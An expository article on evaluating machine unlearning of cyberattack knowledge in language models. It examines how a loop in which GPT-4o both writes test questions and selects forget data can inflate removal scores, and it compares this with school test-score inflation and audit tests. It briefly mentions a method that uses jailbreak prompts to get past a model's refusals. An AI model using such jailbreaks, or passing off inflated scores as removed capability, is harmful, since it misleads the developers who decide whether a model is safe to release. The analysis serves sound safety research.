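# When the Evaluator Also Writes the Unlearning Data: Inflated Scores and Independent Checks on Capability Removal

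## How one system comes to test a model and write its unlearning data

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Developers of large language models use it when a model has learned something they do not want to make available to every user, such as how to break into a computer network. To check whether it worked, they usually ask the model questions about that subject before and after the training and report how far its score fell.

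Some researchers have automated both the testing and the preparation of unlearning data in a test-and-unlearn loop. Their software questions an unlearned model, identifies topics on which it still does well, assembles more training data on those topics, trains the model again and repeats the test. The best documented example is UNCD-Agent, which Lang, Guo and colleagues described in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025). The loop is efficient and targets the topics the model still knows, but the same test guides the training and measures the result, so the score can fall further than the model's knowledge does.

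### Forget sets, retain sets and four-option questions

Unlearning is older than today's language models. Lizzo and Heck write in *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) that it began with privacy. When somebody withdraws a record, the model should behave as though it had never seen it. Retraining from scratch without the record achieves this exactly. An early shortcut, SISA, splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so a deletion means retraining only the sub-models that saw the record. Neither method is practical for a model with billions of parameters that has already finished training, so work on language models mostly adjusts the finished weights.

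The adjustment usually needs two bodies of text. The forget set stands for the knowledge to remove, and the retain set for the knowledge to keep. Each can have a training part, which changes the weights, and a test part, which only measures the outcome. Many methods minimise a sum of two losses, one for each training part. In gradient ascent with a retain term, one of the simplest, the sum is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

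where $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets and $f_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the text $x$. Ordinary training raises that probability, and the second term does so for the retain set. The first term has the opposite sign and pushes the probability of the forget text down. A logarithm has no lower limit, so the first term never runs out of room: making the forget text still less likely always lowers the loss, long after the model has stopped producing it. Lizzo and Heck accordingly warn that gradient ascent is unstable at scale and often damages unrelated abilities. The retain term is there to hold it back.

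The standard for success depends on what the developer wants to remove. Lang and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of particular documents, such as copyrighted books, from capability removal, which targets an ability or a whole field of knowledge. For document removal, the clear reference point is a model trained without those documents. Capability removal has no such reference point, because an ability such as attacking computers can arise from signals scattered throughout the training data. Lang and colleagues argue that retraining on a cleaned dataset would not remove that ability. Researchers therefore rely heavily on test questions.

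Those questions are commonly multiple choice with four options, because a program can mark thousands of them. A model without the tested knowledge should score about 25% by guessing, not zero. The removal score is the drop from the first test to the second. A model that falls from 60% to 30% has a removal score of 30 points and appears to have little of the knowledge left.

### What UNCD measures

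After unlearning, a model's overall accuracy can fall while its knowledge of one dangerous topic stays intact. Lang and colleagues, most of them at the University of Notre Dame, built UNCD (unlearning evaluation using cognitive diagnosis) to detect this remaining knowledge. They posted the paper in February 2025 and revised it that July. UNCD borrows cognitive diagnosis from education research, where it means using a pupil's right and wrong answers to work out which separate concepts the pupil has mastered.

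Their benchmark covers cyberattacks and has separate material for training and testing. For training, they collected public threat intelligence reports, in which security analysts describe real attacks, and kept those longer than 500 words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then graded each report from 0 to 5 for how much usable attack detail it contained. Reports graded 5 went into the forget set, which has 4,900 samples, and those graded below 2 went into the retain set, which has 8,300.

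Most of the test questions draw on a different source, MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. Its entries include techniques (how an attacker does something), tactics (why) and the real tools that use these techniques. GPT-4o wrote about 26,000 easy questions from the technique descriptions, each on one technique. It wrote about 8,000 harder ones from the entries on tools, each presenting a scenario and involving 2.1 techniques on average. Another 2,000 questions test harmless computer science. Seven doctoral students checked the questions for accuracy, relevance and quality.

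The Q-matrix is a table of zeros and ones that links questions to concepts. Each row is a question, each column is a concept, and a 1 means that the question tests the concept. For example, a hypothetical question about an attacker who sends a phishing email and then records the victim's keystrokes would have a 1 under "initial access", a 1 under "credential access", and zeros elsewhere. In the main experiments, the concepts are broad domains like these, taken from the ATT&CK tactics.

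Each version of a language model then plays the part of a student. Lang and colleagues saved every unlearning run at four points, which with eight methods and the original makes 33 students for each base model. That is a small class for a technique designed for schools, so they added synthetic students by resampling the recorded answers. The diagnosis model predicts whether student $i$ will get question $j$ right:

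$$\hat{y}_{ij}=\sigma\Big(f\big((\theta_{s_i}-\beta_{e_j})\odot Q_{e_j}\big)\Big)$$

$\theta_{s_i}$ holds the student's ability on each concept, and $\beta_{e_j}$ holds the question's difficulty on each. The operator $\odot$ multiplies the differences between them, concept by concept, by the question's row of the Q-matrix, which removes the concepts the question does not test. The function $f$ always rises with ability, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the recorded answers. The fitted abilities are the diagnosis, and their average over all the attack concepts is a single mastery score.

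Lang and colleagues fitted two models of this type, NCDM and ICDM, on samples of about 5,000 and 2,500 questions. In a third method, which requires no fitting, GPT-4o reads about 100 sampled questions with the tested model's answers and labels that model's knowledge of each concept good, fair or bad.

All three use only answers to the benchmark's own questions, so if training changes the answers for some reason other than lost knowledge, the diagnosed mastery changes too. The reliability check, the "degree of agreement", has the same limitation. It measures whether a student with higher diagnosed mastery of a concept answers more of that concept's questions correctly, so it can detect a badly fitted model but not a test that no longer measures the knowledge it is meant to measure.

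### What the first round of unlearning did

Lang and colleagues ran eight unlearning methods on two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Six of the methods are gradient ascent and a gentler relative, negative preference optimisation, each in three forms: alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs on the retain set. The seventh, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activations on forget text. The eighth, task vectors, first trains a copy of the model to be better at the unwanted subject and then subtracts the difference in weights. The results for Llama-3-8B were these, in per cent except for fluency, where 1 is the lowest possible grade and 10 the highest:

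| Model | Attack questions | Diagnosed mastery (NCDM) | Harmless computer science | General knowledge (MMLU) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.96 | 57.26 | 57.19 | 62.19 | 5.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.86 | 7.83 | 16.00 | 28.56 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 16.81 | 21.05 | 30.17 | 59.84 | 3.97 |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 56.27 | 53.91 | 52.13 | 55.70 | 1.01 |
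| Preference optimisation | 29.75 | 39.98 | 33.37 | 22.95 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimisation, retain training | 50.10 | 48.02 | 55.27 | 59.96 | 5.18 |
| Preference optimisation, drift penalty | 57.39 | 48.76 | 52.34 | 56.15 | 1.03 |
| RMU | 58.68 | 55.43 | 56.55 | 61.13 | 5.39 |
| Task vectors | 56.47 | 53.98 | 49.57 | 34.20 | 1.01 |

The diagnosis found that the model was still proficient in some areas after gradient ascent with retain training, even though this method's scores looked the best. Accuracy on attack questions fell from 61.96% to 16.81%, a removal score of 45 points, while general knowledge fell by barely two points. The remaining areas included "collection", the gathering of data from a system that an attacker has already entered. The diagnosis also showed a difference between the two methods with a drift penalty, which ended within about a point of each other in accuracy.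 Gradient ascent with the penalty had mainly removed "resource development" (an attacker's preparations), while preference optimisation with the penalty had weakened several concepts at once.

Accuracy on harmless computer science nearly halved, a larger loss than the general knowledge scores show. Retain tests only detect losses in the material they cover. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* reports damage that standard benchmarks had missed. It generates new test cases both near the removed content and further from it, and unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to up to 98.7% of these cases, although the original model could answer them.

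The 16.81% score is strangely low, since a model that knew nothing should score around 25%. The model may be avoiding right answers, which would require recognising them. It seems more likely that a damaged model favours one option whatever the question, and the right answers may be unevenly spread across the options, since GPT-4o had to randomise their positions by following an instruction. The results for plain gradient ascent fit this explanation. It left a badly damaged model that scored near chance on MMLU, a general exam that GPT-4o did not write, but only 13.86% and 16.00% on the two GPT-4o question sets. Whatever the cause, accuracy below 25% no longer measures knowledge, so the last eight points of that removal score should not count as removal.

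Across the models, accuracy correlates with NCDM mastery at 0.93 and with the GPT-4o diagnosis at 0.66. (The running text gives a p-value of 0.03 for the first correlation, but the results table gives 0.00 and lists 0.03 for the second.) Lang and colleagues take the 0.93 correlation as validation of their mastery score. It is rather weak validation, because both numbers are calculated from answers to the same bank of questions and would move together even if those answers had become a poor guide to what the model knows. In the nearest thing to a second test, mastery came out much the same on the hard questions as on the full set, but GPT-4o wrote both sets.

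### From diagnosis to new training data

After the first round of unlearning, UNCD-Agent selects the models whose accuracy remains well above 25% and uses the diagnosis to identify which concepts survived. A person can make the final choice, or it can be based on a statistical threshold. For Llama-3-8B the choice was "privilege escalation", which means gaining more rights on a system than its owner granted. It had survived in four of the unlearned versions: both drift-penalty runs, RMU and task vectors. For Mistral-7B the choice was "initial access", the first foothold in a network, which had survived in three. GPT-4o then supplied an additional forget set on the chosen concept, and Lang and colleagues put the models through further unlearning and diagnosed them again.

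They report that proficiency on the chosen concepts fell. The February version adds that the models suffered "a slight utility degradation", a remark absent from the July text. The agent's success would barely change overall accuracy, because only 1,338 of the roughly 34,000 attack questions touch privilege escalation. Taking a model from 60% to guessing on those questions would lower its total accuracy by about 1.4 points. The evidence that the agent works therefore depends on the concept-level diagnosis, which was also used to choose the concept.

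One model turns up at almost every stage:

| Job | Who or what did it | Material used |
|---|---|---|
| Grading reports for the first forget and retain sets | GPT-4o | Threat intelligence reports |
| Writing the test questions | GPT-4o, with review by seven students | ATT&CK entries, computer science topics |
| Diagnosing what survived | NCDM and ICDM, or GPT-4o | Answers to the test questions |
| Supplying the extra forget set | GPT-4o | Threat intelligence reports |
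| Diagnosing again | UNCD, as before | Answers to questions from the same benchmark |

Lang and colleagues say that the extra data came from the threat reports they had already collected and from additional prompts, and they do not mention feeding in test questions. The prompts they print are stricter than the phrase "generate data" suggests. They give GPT-4o a text and a definition of privilege escalation, and tell it to copy out relevant passages without comment, or return nothing if there are none. On that evidence, the extra forget set consists of sentences that human analysts wrote and GPT-4o selected. The test questions came from a separate source, ATT&CK, so it would be unfair to describe this as training on the test.

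The questions and the training data are still linked, though less directly. How GPT-4o classified privilege escalation shaped the questions and then the selection of passages, and the ATT&CK categories organise both. Related models tend to share habits and preferences, and here a single model did both tasks. Lang and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations, noting that a single AI model generated the evaluation data and suggesting the use of several. They used the same benchmark to find the leftover knowledge and to confirm its removal, and neither version of the paper describes held-out questions, meaning questions that neither the training data nor the system that wrote it has drawn on.

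### Why researchers want models to write forget sets

Having a system write the forget set is attractive mostly because expert-made sets are expensive. The expert-made sets in common use come with WMDP, a benchmark of four-option questions on hazardous knowledge that Li and colleagues published in 2024. To build them, specialists had to define the threat, choose subfields, find good sources and filter the texts. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such work could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a cost that would recur for each new field.

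Their substitute takes only the name of the field as input. GPT-4o-mini lists ten subfields, then writes 20 bullet points on each subfield for each of four kinds of reader, from primary school pupils to doctoral students. It turns each of the 800 points into five textbook chapters. The 20,000 longest sentences from these 4,000 chapters become the forget set. Removing the intermediate steps made the text more repetitive. It also made unlearning worse in biosecurity but had little effect on unlearning in cybersecurity.

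Zhu and colleagues compared these textbooks with the expert WMDP sets on two models, with three unlearning methods and in two fields. They rated each result by a utility score that gives equal weight to the percentage fall on WMDP questions and the percentage change on general tests. The textbook set beat the expert set in three of the twelve pairings and came within one point in three more. They call the two sets comparable, which is fair for cybersecurity but generous for biosecurity. With RMU, both sets lowered Mistral-7B's biosecurity accuracy from 67.5% to 30.9%, but on Llama-3-8B the expert set lowered it to 27.8% and the textbook set only to 49.2%.

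The way Zhu and colleagues chose unlearning settings, such as how strongly to unlearn and for how many steps, introduces a milder form of the loop's problem. For RMU, the listed values give 72 combinations, counting four random seeds. Zhu and colleagues ran all the combinations, kept the three runs with the best utility score, and reported the average of those three. WMDP accuracy makes up half of that score and is also the removal result they report. Some of the chosen runs will have scored best by luck on those particular questions, so the reported drops in accuracy are probably a little too large. Every forget set in the comparison had the same advantage, so the ranking should be less affected than the absolute figures.

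*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents BiForget, a system in which the model about to undergo unlearning writes its own forget set, instead of an outside writer. The model first lists concepts in the field and writes about them. BiForget then uses jailbreak prompts to try to get past the model's refusals, and selects answers to which the model gives unusually high probability, a sign of memorised text. Generation stops when new samples no longer add much variety. The idea is that a model's own output matches what it knows better than a textbook written by a stronger model would.

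On Llama-3-8B, the BiForget set did better than the expert set in biosecurity with all three unlearning methods that Xu and colleagues tried. With RMU, for example, it lowered the score from 71.1% to 26.5%, while the expert set lowered it to 28.4%. In cybersecurity it did worse with all three methods, by margins from under one point to nearly seven. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity, which made the text it generated poorer. This looks like a general limit of self-written forget sets, since they leave out any knowledge that the model does not produce when generating them.

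Xu and colleagues also re-ran the textbook recipe. With ELM, another unlearning method, Zhu and colleagues had reduced Llama-3-8B's biosecurity score to 45.0%, but Xu and colleagues reduced it only to 60.2%. With RMU, Xu and colleagues got the lower score, 33.0% against 49.2%. Since two teams using the same base model and recipe can differ by about 15 points, whoever chooses the settings has a lot of room to influence the score, and more if they base the choice on the same test they report.

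Tests are now written automatically as well. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, generated more than 69,000 audit questions for an unlearning benchmark on news articles and 111,000 for its counterpart on books. They found that redundant knowledge among the questions could raise a measure of word overlap with the removed text from 19.7% to 26.1%. This error is the opposite of an inflated unlearning score, since it makes a model seem to remember more than it does, but it shows that the choice of questions can change a score by about a third without any change to the model.

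### The gap between the score and the knowledge

The difficulty can now take a more exact form. A removal score is supposed to support a conclusion about a target, meaning the whole body of knowledge that the developer wants gone. Let $A_T$ be a model's accuracy on the test, and $A_*$ the accuracy it would have over all the questions that one could fairly ask about the target. Score inflation is then

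$$\big(A_T^{\text{before}}-A_T^{\text{after}}\big)-\big(A_*^{\text{before}}-A_*^{\text{after}}\big)$$

If accuracy falls by 20 points on the test and would fall by 12 over the whole target, the inflation is 8 points. Nobody can observe $A_*$ directly, but re-tests with new questions can estimate it. (Even $A_*$ stands in for knowledge imperfectly, because a model may fail to answer and still have the knowledge in its weights.)

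Ordinary unlearning can inflate a score too. Training may focus mainly on the parts of the target that the test covers (reallocation) or on incidental details such as wording and format (coaching). A loop creates more opportunities for both, because each round uses the last test's results to target the training. In UNCD-Agent, coaching on the four-option format seems unlikely because the extra data consists of report prose. Reallocation is easier to imagine, since the model could lose the exploits and tools that analysts' reports and ATT&CK both cover at length but keep less publicised ways to gain the same rights.

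It is unknown whether this happened, because the published results are compatible both with real and complete removal of privilege escalation and with a good deal of inflation. Lang and colleagues did not measure the inflation, and neither did Zhu and colleagues or Xu and colleagues for their own forget sets. Part of the check would have been easy. Half of the 1,338 questions on privilege escalation could be used to diagnose the model, and the other half to score it after the extra training. This would guard against a concept looking worse than it was on one set of questions and then seeming to improve on the re-test. It would not guard against patterns common to everything GPT-4o wrote or selected, because both halves would have the same author. Someone else would have to write the questions to rule those out.

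## Theory: why a score can change more than the knowledge behind it

Schools had this problem long before language models did. When American states began to judge schools by their test results, some scores rose much faster than pupils' knowledge. In *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) set out an explanation that is still used. Ho and Polikoff (2025) call it "Koretzian inflation theory" in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*.

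Little in the theory requires the test-taker to be human, and researchers already use ideas from school and psychological testing to judge AI benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) treats a benchmark as a kind of school exam, whose scores are meaningful only to the extent that its tasks represent the subject.

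### What goes into a score

Almost every test is a small sample. In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2011) gives the example of a 40-word vocabulary test. Those words matter mainly because they represent the thousands of others that a person might know.

In the framework, a performance element is anything that affects the score or matters to the conclusion people draw from it. Understanding Pythagoras' theorem is one, and so is being used to multiple-choice questions. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, write the score $\zeta$ as a function of performance on all the elements, $\pi$, and define the test weight $\lambda_i$ of element $i$ as a partial derivative:

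$$\zeta=f(\pi),\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial \pi_i}$$

The test weight is how far the score moves when performance on that element moves slightly and everything else stays put. Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the target. Koretz and Béguin doubt that anyone can put inference weights into exact mathematical form, because people seldom spell out everything they want a score to tell them. Still, treating them as numbers $w_i$ shows where inflation comes from. If unlearning lowers performance on element $i$ by a small amount $\Delta_i$, then

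$$\text{score inflation}\approx\sum_i(\lambda_i-w_i)\,\Delta_i$$

An element adds to the error only if its two weights differ and the training changes it. The elements fall into three groups:

| Group | Test weight | Inference weight | Example from a test of cyberattack knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | Above zero | Above zero | An attack technique that a question asks about |
| Relevant but untested | Zero | Above zero | A way of carrying out the technique that no question mentions |
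| Tested but irrelevant | Above zero | Zero | Skill at picking one of four lettered options |

The untested group is usually very large. Koretz and Béguin point out that a test can include every item in a curriculum and still miss most of what matters, because each item can take so many forms. Real tests often leave out some items entirely. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, describes two algebra standards in New York's eighth-grade curriculum, one tested six times in four years and the other not at all. Matching tests more closely to the curriculum helps, but Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that this is not enough to prevent inflation. An unlearning benchmark with a question on every technique in a public catalogue would have the same weakness, since one technique may cover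 dozens of tools and workarounds.

Gaps like these do little harm when nobody is preparing for the test, because people who know more of the tested part of a subject generally know more of the rest. Preparation can change knowledge of the tested part without changing the rest, which makes the score a less reliable guide to the whole. So even if a benchmark measured knowledge well in ordinary models, that is little evidence that it still does after unlearning aimed at changing its results.

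### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

A maths teacher reallocates by dropping a topic that never comes up in the exam to spend longer on one that always does. The pupils may master the favoured topic, so their marks on it can be accurate. People go wrong only when they treat the total as a measure of the whole subject. In unlearning, the equivalent is concentrating the forget data on the techniques that the benchmark covers. The model does lose those techniques, but it keeps more of the others than its score suggests.

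Coaching exploits details of test questions that don't matter to the target. Koretz and Béguin cite a preparation book for a Massachusetts exam whose questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally had whole-number answers. The book told pupils to rely on the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who memorises these can answer the questions without being able to apply the theorem to other triangles. In New York, four of the five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation asked which of four numbers was largest, always with powers of ten. Koretz observes that pupils could learn to look for the biggest exponent without knowing what an exponent is. So coaching can distort the score on a single topic as well as the total score.

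A coached model might get worse at four-option questions, or refuse questions phrased a certain way, yet still explain the same attack in ordinary prose. Coaching a model to score lower is probably easier than coaching a pupil to score higher. The pupil needs a trick that produces right answers, but almost any damage to the way a model answers will lower its score, as the below-chance results of some of Lang and colleagues' models suggest.

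Cheating in schools includes giving pupils the answers and altering their answer sheets. Ho and Polikoff cite a Chicago study that used unusual patterns in test scores to estimate that about 5% of teachers had probably cheated. Koretz leaves cheating out of the analysis of test design because it can happen with almost any test. The closest counterpart to cheating in unlearning is putting the test questions into the forget set, so that the model learns to fail those questions. In an automated loop this could happen without anyone intending it, because a system that has just read the questions a model got right may reproduce them, lightly reworded, in the data it writes. The score would be just as wrong as if the copying were deliberate.

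Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, rejects the idea that high stakes inflate scores by encouraging teachers to teach to the test. Phelps cites John Cannell, a doctor who found in the 1980s that every state using certain national tests reported above-average pupils, and who blamed cheating by educators. If cheating were the only cause of inflation, keeping the questions secret would prevent it. But secrecy does not prevent reallocation, because a teacher, or a program that generates forget data, only needs to know which topics the test covers, and a diagnosis broken down by topic provides that information.

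Koretz traces both reallocation and coaching to tests that sample a subject thinly and predictably. Ho and Polikoff add that even a random sample is vulnerable once people can predict it. Koretz names two further conditions, that educators notice the pattern and that they have an effective way to exploit it. A test-and-unlearn loop can meet all three conditions more fully than any school. If the loop reuses its questions, the test is perfectly predictable. The system that prepares the data receives the pattern through the diagnosis, and further training is a very effective way to change a model's answers.

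The usual explanation for score inflation in schools is Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell. It holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. The pressure need not be official. According to Koretz, teachers in the first study to measure score inflation felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no concrete penalties of the kind common today. A loop can inflate a score without any pressure, because its program repeatedly selects data and settings by their effect on that score.

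### A worked example of reallocation

Suppose that a field consists of 100 equally important concepts and that a benchmark tests 40 of them. The model's mastery of every concept is 0.80, meaning that it knows the answers to 80% of the questions one could ask about it. A loop then generates forget data on the tested concepts. Training cuts mastery to 0.16 on those 40 and, because the concepts are related, to 0.64 on the other 60. (All these numbers are invented.)

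On the test, mastery has fallen from 0.80 to 0.16, which looks like 80% removal. Mastery of the whole field is now

$$0.4\times0.16+0.6\times0.64=0.448$$

so the training has removed only 44% of what the model knew.

Benchmarks report accuracy, not mastery. If the model guesses among four options whenever it does not know the answer, its accuracy is $0.25+0.75m$, where $m$ is its mastery:

| Concepts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in points |
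|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tested | 85% | 37% | 48 |
| 60 untested | 85% | 73% | 12 |
| Whole field | 85% | 58.6% | 26.4 |

The score inflation is 48 minus 26.4, or 21.6 points. There is no coaching or cheating in the example, and every question on the test measures its own concept correctly. If the test covers a share $p$ of the concepts, and accuracy falls by $d_T$ on the tested ones and $d_U$ on the rest, the inflation is

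$$(1-p)(d_T-d_U)$$

which here is $0.6\times(48-12)=21.6$. It disappears if the test covers everything, or if the training removes untested concepts as thoroughly as tested ones.

The same arithmetic shows how a loop could select worse data. Suppose a second forget set cuts mastery to 0.32 on all 100 concepts. It removes 60% of the field, compared with 44% for the narrow set, but it leaves the model with 49% accuracy on the test, compared with 37%. Any program or researcher choosing the set with the lowest test score would choose the narrow one.

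### The highest score is partly luck

Another error can arise before any unlearning. A loop selects the domain with the highest remaining score, and the highest of several measured scores tends to be too high, because a domain is more likely to rank first if luck raised its score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes classroom auctions of a jar worth \$8.00, where the average winning bid was \$10.01. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) notes the same bias in machine learning when researchers pick the model that did best on a test and then report its score on that test.

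*Valuing Winners* (2026) lists several definitions of the curse. The relevant one here is the gap between the estimate for the chosen option and that option's own true value. When $N$ options are equally good and their measurement errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the average gap is

$$\sigma\, m_N$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error and $m_N$ is the average value of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

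Suppose a model knows 14 domains equally well, with a true accuracy of 0.50 on each, and researchers measure each domain with 50 questions. The typical error is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/50}\approx0.071$, and $m_{14}$ is about 1.70. Their product is 0.12, so the highest measured score will average about 0.62. If the researchers retest the domain with that score on 50 fresh questions, they should expect 0.50, a drop of about 12 points with no change to the model.

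This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. *Regressive research*, which criticises psychology experiments that sort people by a test score, considers the extreme case of a test no better than a coin toss. Such a test would pick out people no different from anyone else, so conclusions about them as a group would be spurious.

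The illusory fall shrinks with more questions, from about 6 points with 200 per domain to under 3 with 1,000. It is largest when knowledge is equal across domains and smaller when one domain really does stand out, since that domain would come first without luck. Many researchers would miss the problem if they never calculated how uncertain their scores were. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of them.

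Using the same questions before and after training avoids the illusory fall, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same question would score 62% both times if nothing had changed. But reusing the questions conceals question-specific suppression, in which training spoils the answers to the questions that guided it and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Luck can also still exaggerate the result. If the training wipes out the whole domain and the model has to guess, its accuracy on the reused questions drops 37 points, from 62% to 25%, while its accuracy over the whole domain drops only 25 points, from 50% to 25%.

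*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* classes this kind of reuse as circular analysis. Its example is a study of neurons whose average firing rate does not change after an intervention. If researchers split the neurons by how active they were before the intervention, the quiet ones seem to become more active and the active ones quieter, even if the intervention does nothing.

The remedy is to choose the domain with one set of questions and take both the before and the after score from held-out ones:

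| Source of the before score | Source of the after score | Average fall if nothing changes | Can it reveal question-specific suppression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic questions | New questions | About 12 points | Yes, but mixed with luck |
| Diagnostic questions | The same questions | None | No |
| Held-out questions | The same held-out questions | None | Yes, by comparison with the diagnostic questions |

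People often use new questions after unlearning but forget that the starting score needs them too. Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients join a trial while their pain is at its worst, because those patients would probably have improved anyway. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests measuring patients repeatedly before treatment to better estimate their usual state.

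Using data twice is not always a mistake. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that blanket warnings against it go too far, and Zrnic and Fithian offer a correction that lets researchers draw valid conclusions about a winner from the same data that selected it. Such corrections account for luck in the selection. They were not designed for a loop that then changes the model's answers to the questions used for selection, so held-out questions are worth the extra effort.

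Splitting the data does not fully solve the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which analysts split their sample properly and fit a model that predicts accurately, yet the treatment it recommends has none of the benefit they expect. The model has the wrong form, and optimising against it leads to treatments whose effects it predicts poorly. Similarly, if both halves of a question bank neglect some part of the field, an unlearning loop can leave the model's knowledge of that part intact and still appear successful on the held-out half.

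### One test for two purposes

The economist Derek Neal argues in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (2013) that such trouble is almost unavoidable when one testing system has two purposes. American states wanted their tests both to track what pupils knew and to push teachers to teach well. In his view, the features that make a test good for tracking also make it easy to coach for.

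To compare this year's pupils with last year's, examiners need some questions whose difficulty they already know. If every question were new, a higher average could mean better pupils or an easier paper. Examiners therefore repeat questions, often 20% or more of the previous year's test, or try out questions in advance. They also prefer formats that have worked well before. Standard advice is to make the repeated questions a miniature version of the whole test, which makes old papers even more useful to coaches.

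Neal's most striking example is the American exam for certified public accountants. Between 2005 and 2010, the pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40% to over 50%. In 2011 the examiners introduced a new computer format without significantly changing the section's content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth in a year. It partly recovered in 2012. Neal argues that preparation companies had learned to coach for the old format and had to start again. The only evidence for this is the timing, and the new format may have been harder to use. In that case, scores would still have changed without a matching change in knowledge of accounting, but the drop would not show that the earlier rise came from coaching.

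Neal proposes two separate systems. A stable test with low stakes would track achievement. Another test, used to judge teachers, would have new questions every year in varied formats, so that the best preparation would be to teach the subject. Its main drawback is that nobody could compare its results across years. Neal accepts this because judging teachers only requires ranking pupils who sit the same paper.

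A test-and-unlearn loop also has two purposes, guidance and measurement. Guidance requires many questions sorted by concept, with the results fed back quickly, while a sound final measurement requires held-out questions. The parallel is imperfect because Neal's theory concerns people responding to incentives, and a loop responds to data. But his solution suits unlearning unusually well. A school cannot give this year's paper to last year's pupils as they were then, but a developer can keep a copy of the original model and give it the same new questions as the unlearned one, so their scores can be compared even on a separate test.

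Inflated scores may still rank candidates correctly, which is one defence of using a single test. Neal accepts this defence for the exam that many American graduate schools use to select students. Coaching for it may waste time, but if the stronger applicants learn the tricks just as easily, they still score highest. Likewise, a benchmark could rank unlearning methods fairly if it inflated all their scores by the same amount. Whether it does is an open question, and Koretz reports that in schools inflation varies systematically with the characteristics of pupils and schools. Even a correct ranking would be little use to a developer who has to decide whether enough dangerous knowledge is gone to release a model.

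### When a loop need not inflate its score

Not every loop inflates scores. In the formula for reallocation, inflation is zero when training affects the untested concepts as much as the tested ones. A forget set that covers the whole target evenly could achieve this even if a test prompted its creation. Reading Rockets, an American website about teaching reading, draws a similar distinction between teaching fractions as a subject and drilling pupils on near-copies of likely exam questions. Both prepare pupils for a test, but only the drilling is likely to make the score misleading.

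The economist Eric Hanushek extended this idea by proposing a question bank so large, and so representative of everything pupils should learn, that officials could publish it in advance. Each pupil would get a random selection of questions, so teaching to the test would amount to teaching the subject. Neal objects that this works only if the questions vary in form as well as topic. If the question writers followed the usual guidelines, coaches would soon figure those guidelines out. By the same reasoning, a loop's forget set should cover the field in many forms, not just include every heading in a catalogue.

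Zhu and colleagues' synthetic textbooks come closer to this than data written in response to a diagnosis. Their content is not based on test results, so it does not reproduce the benchmark's gaps, though the model that writes them can still have gaps of its own.

Giving up diagnosis to avoid inflation would make it harder to target the knowledge that remains. Suppose that after a first round of unlearning, a model's mastery is 0.10 on 90 concepts and 0.80 on the other ten. Those ten hold almost half of the remaining knowledge. Training on all 100 again would put more of the model's harmless abilities at risk for little benefit, so it makes sense to find the ten and concentrate on them. Even a noisy diagnosis can be good enough for that, since a wrong choice just wastes some training.

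However, a diagnostic test cannot show how far the training reached beyond the test questions. In the example with 40 tested concepts, test accuracy ends at 37% whatever happens to the other 60. The loop has removed 80% of the model's knowledge of the field if mastery of those 60 also falls to 0.16, but only 32% if it stays at 0.80.

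## Field studies: school test gains compared with a second test

Researchers check for score inflation in schools with an audit test, a second test of much the same skills that nobody has prepared for. If maths scores rise on the test that decides a school's reputation but barely change on the audit test, much of the rise is probably inflation.

Researchers could instead ask teachers how they prepare their pupils. Lorrie Shepard, who worked on one of the earliest audits, agrees in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology) that their answers are useful evidence. But she thinks independent confirmation of what pupils have learned is more convincing, especially to policymakers who suspect teachers of resisting accountability.

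### Why trends are safer to compare than levels

The usual audit test in the United States is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of pupils in certain years. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, describe several features that make it suitable for this purpose. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover far more material than a single test paper could. Trained administrators, rather than the pupils' own teachers, run it. No pupil or school receives a score, so schools have little to gain from drilling pupils for it.

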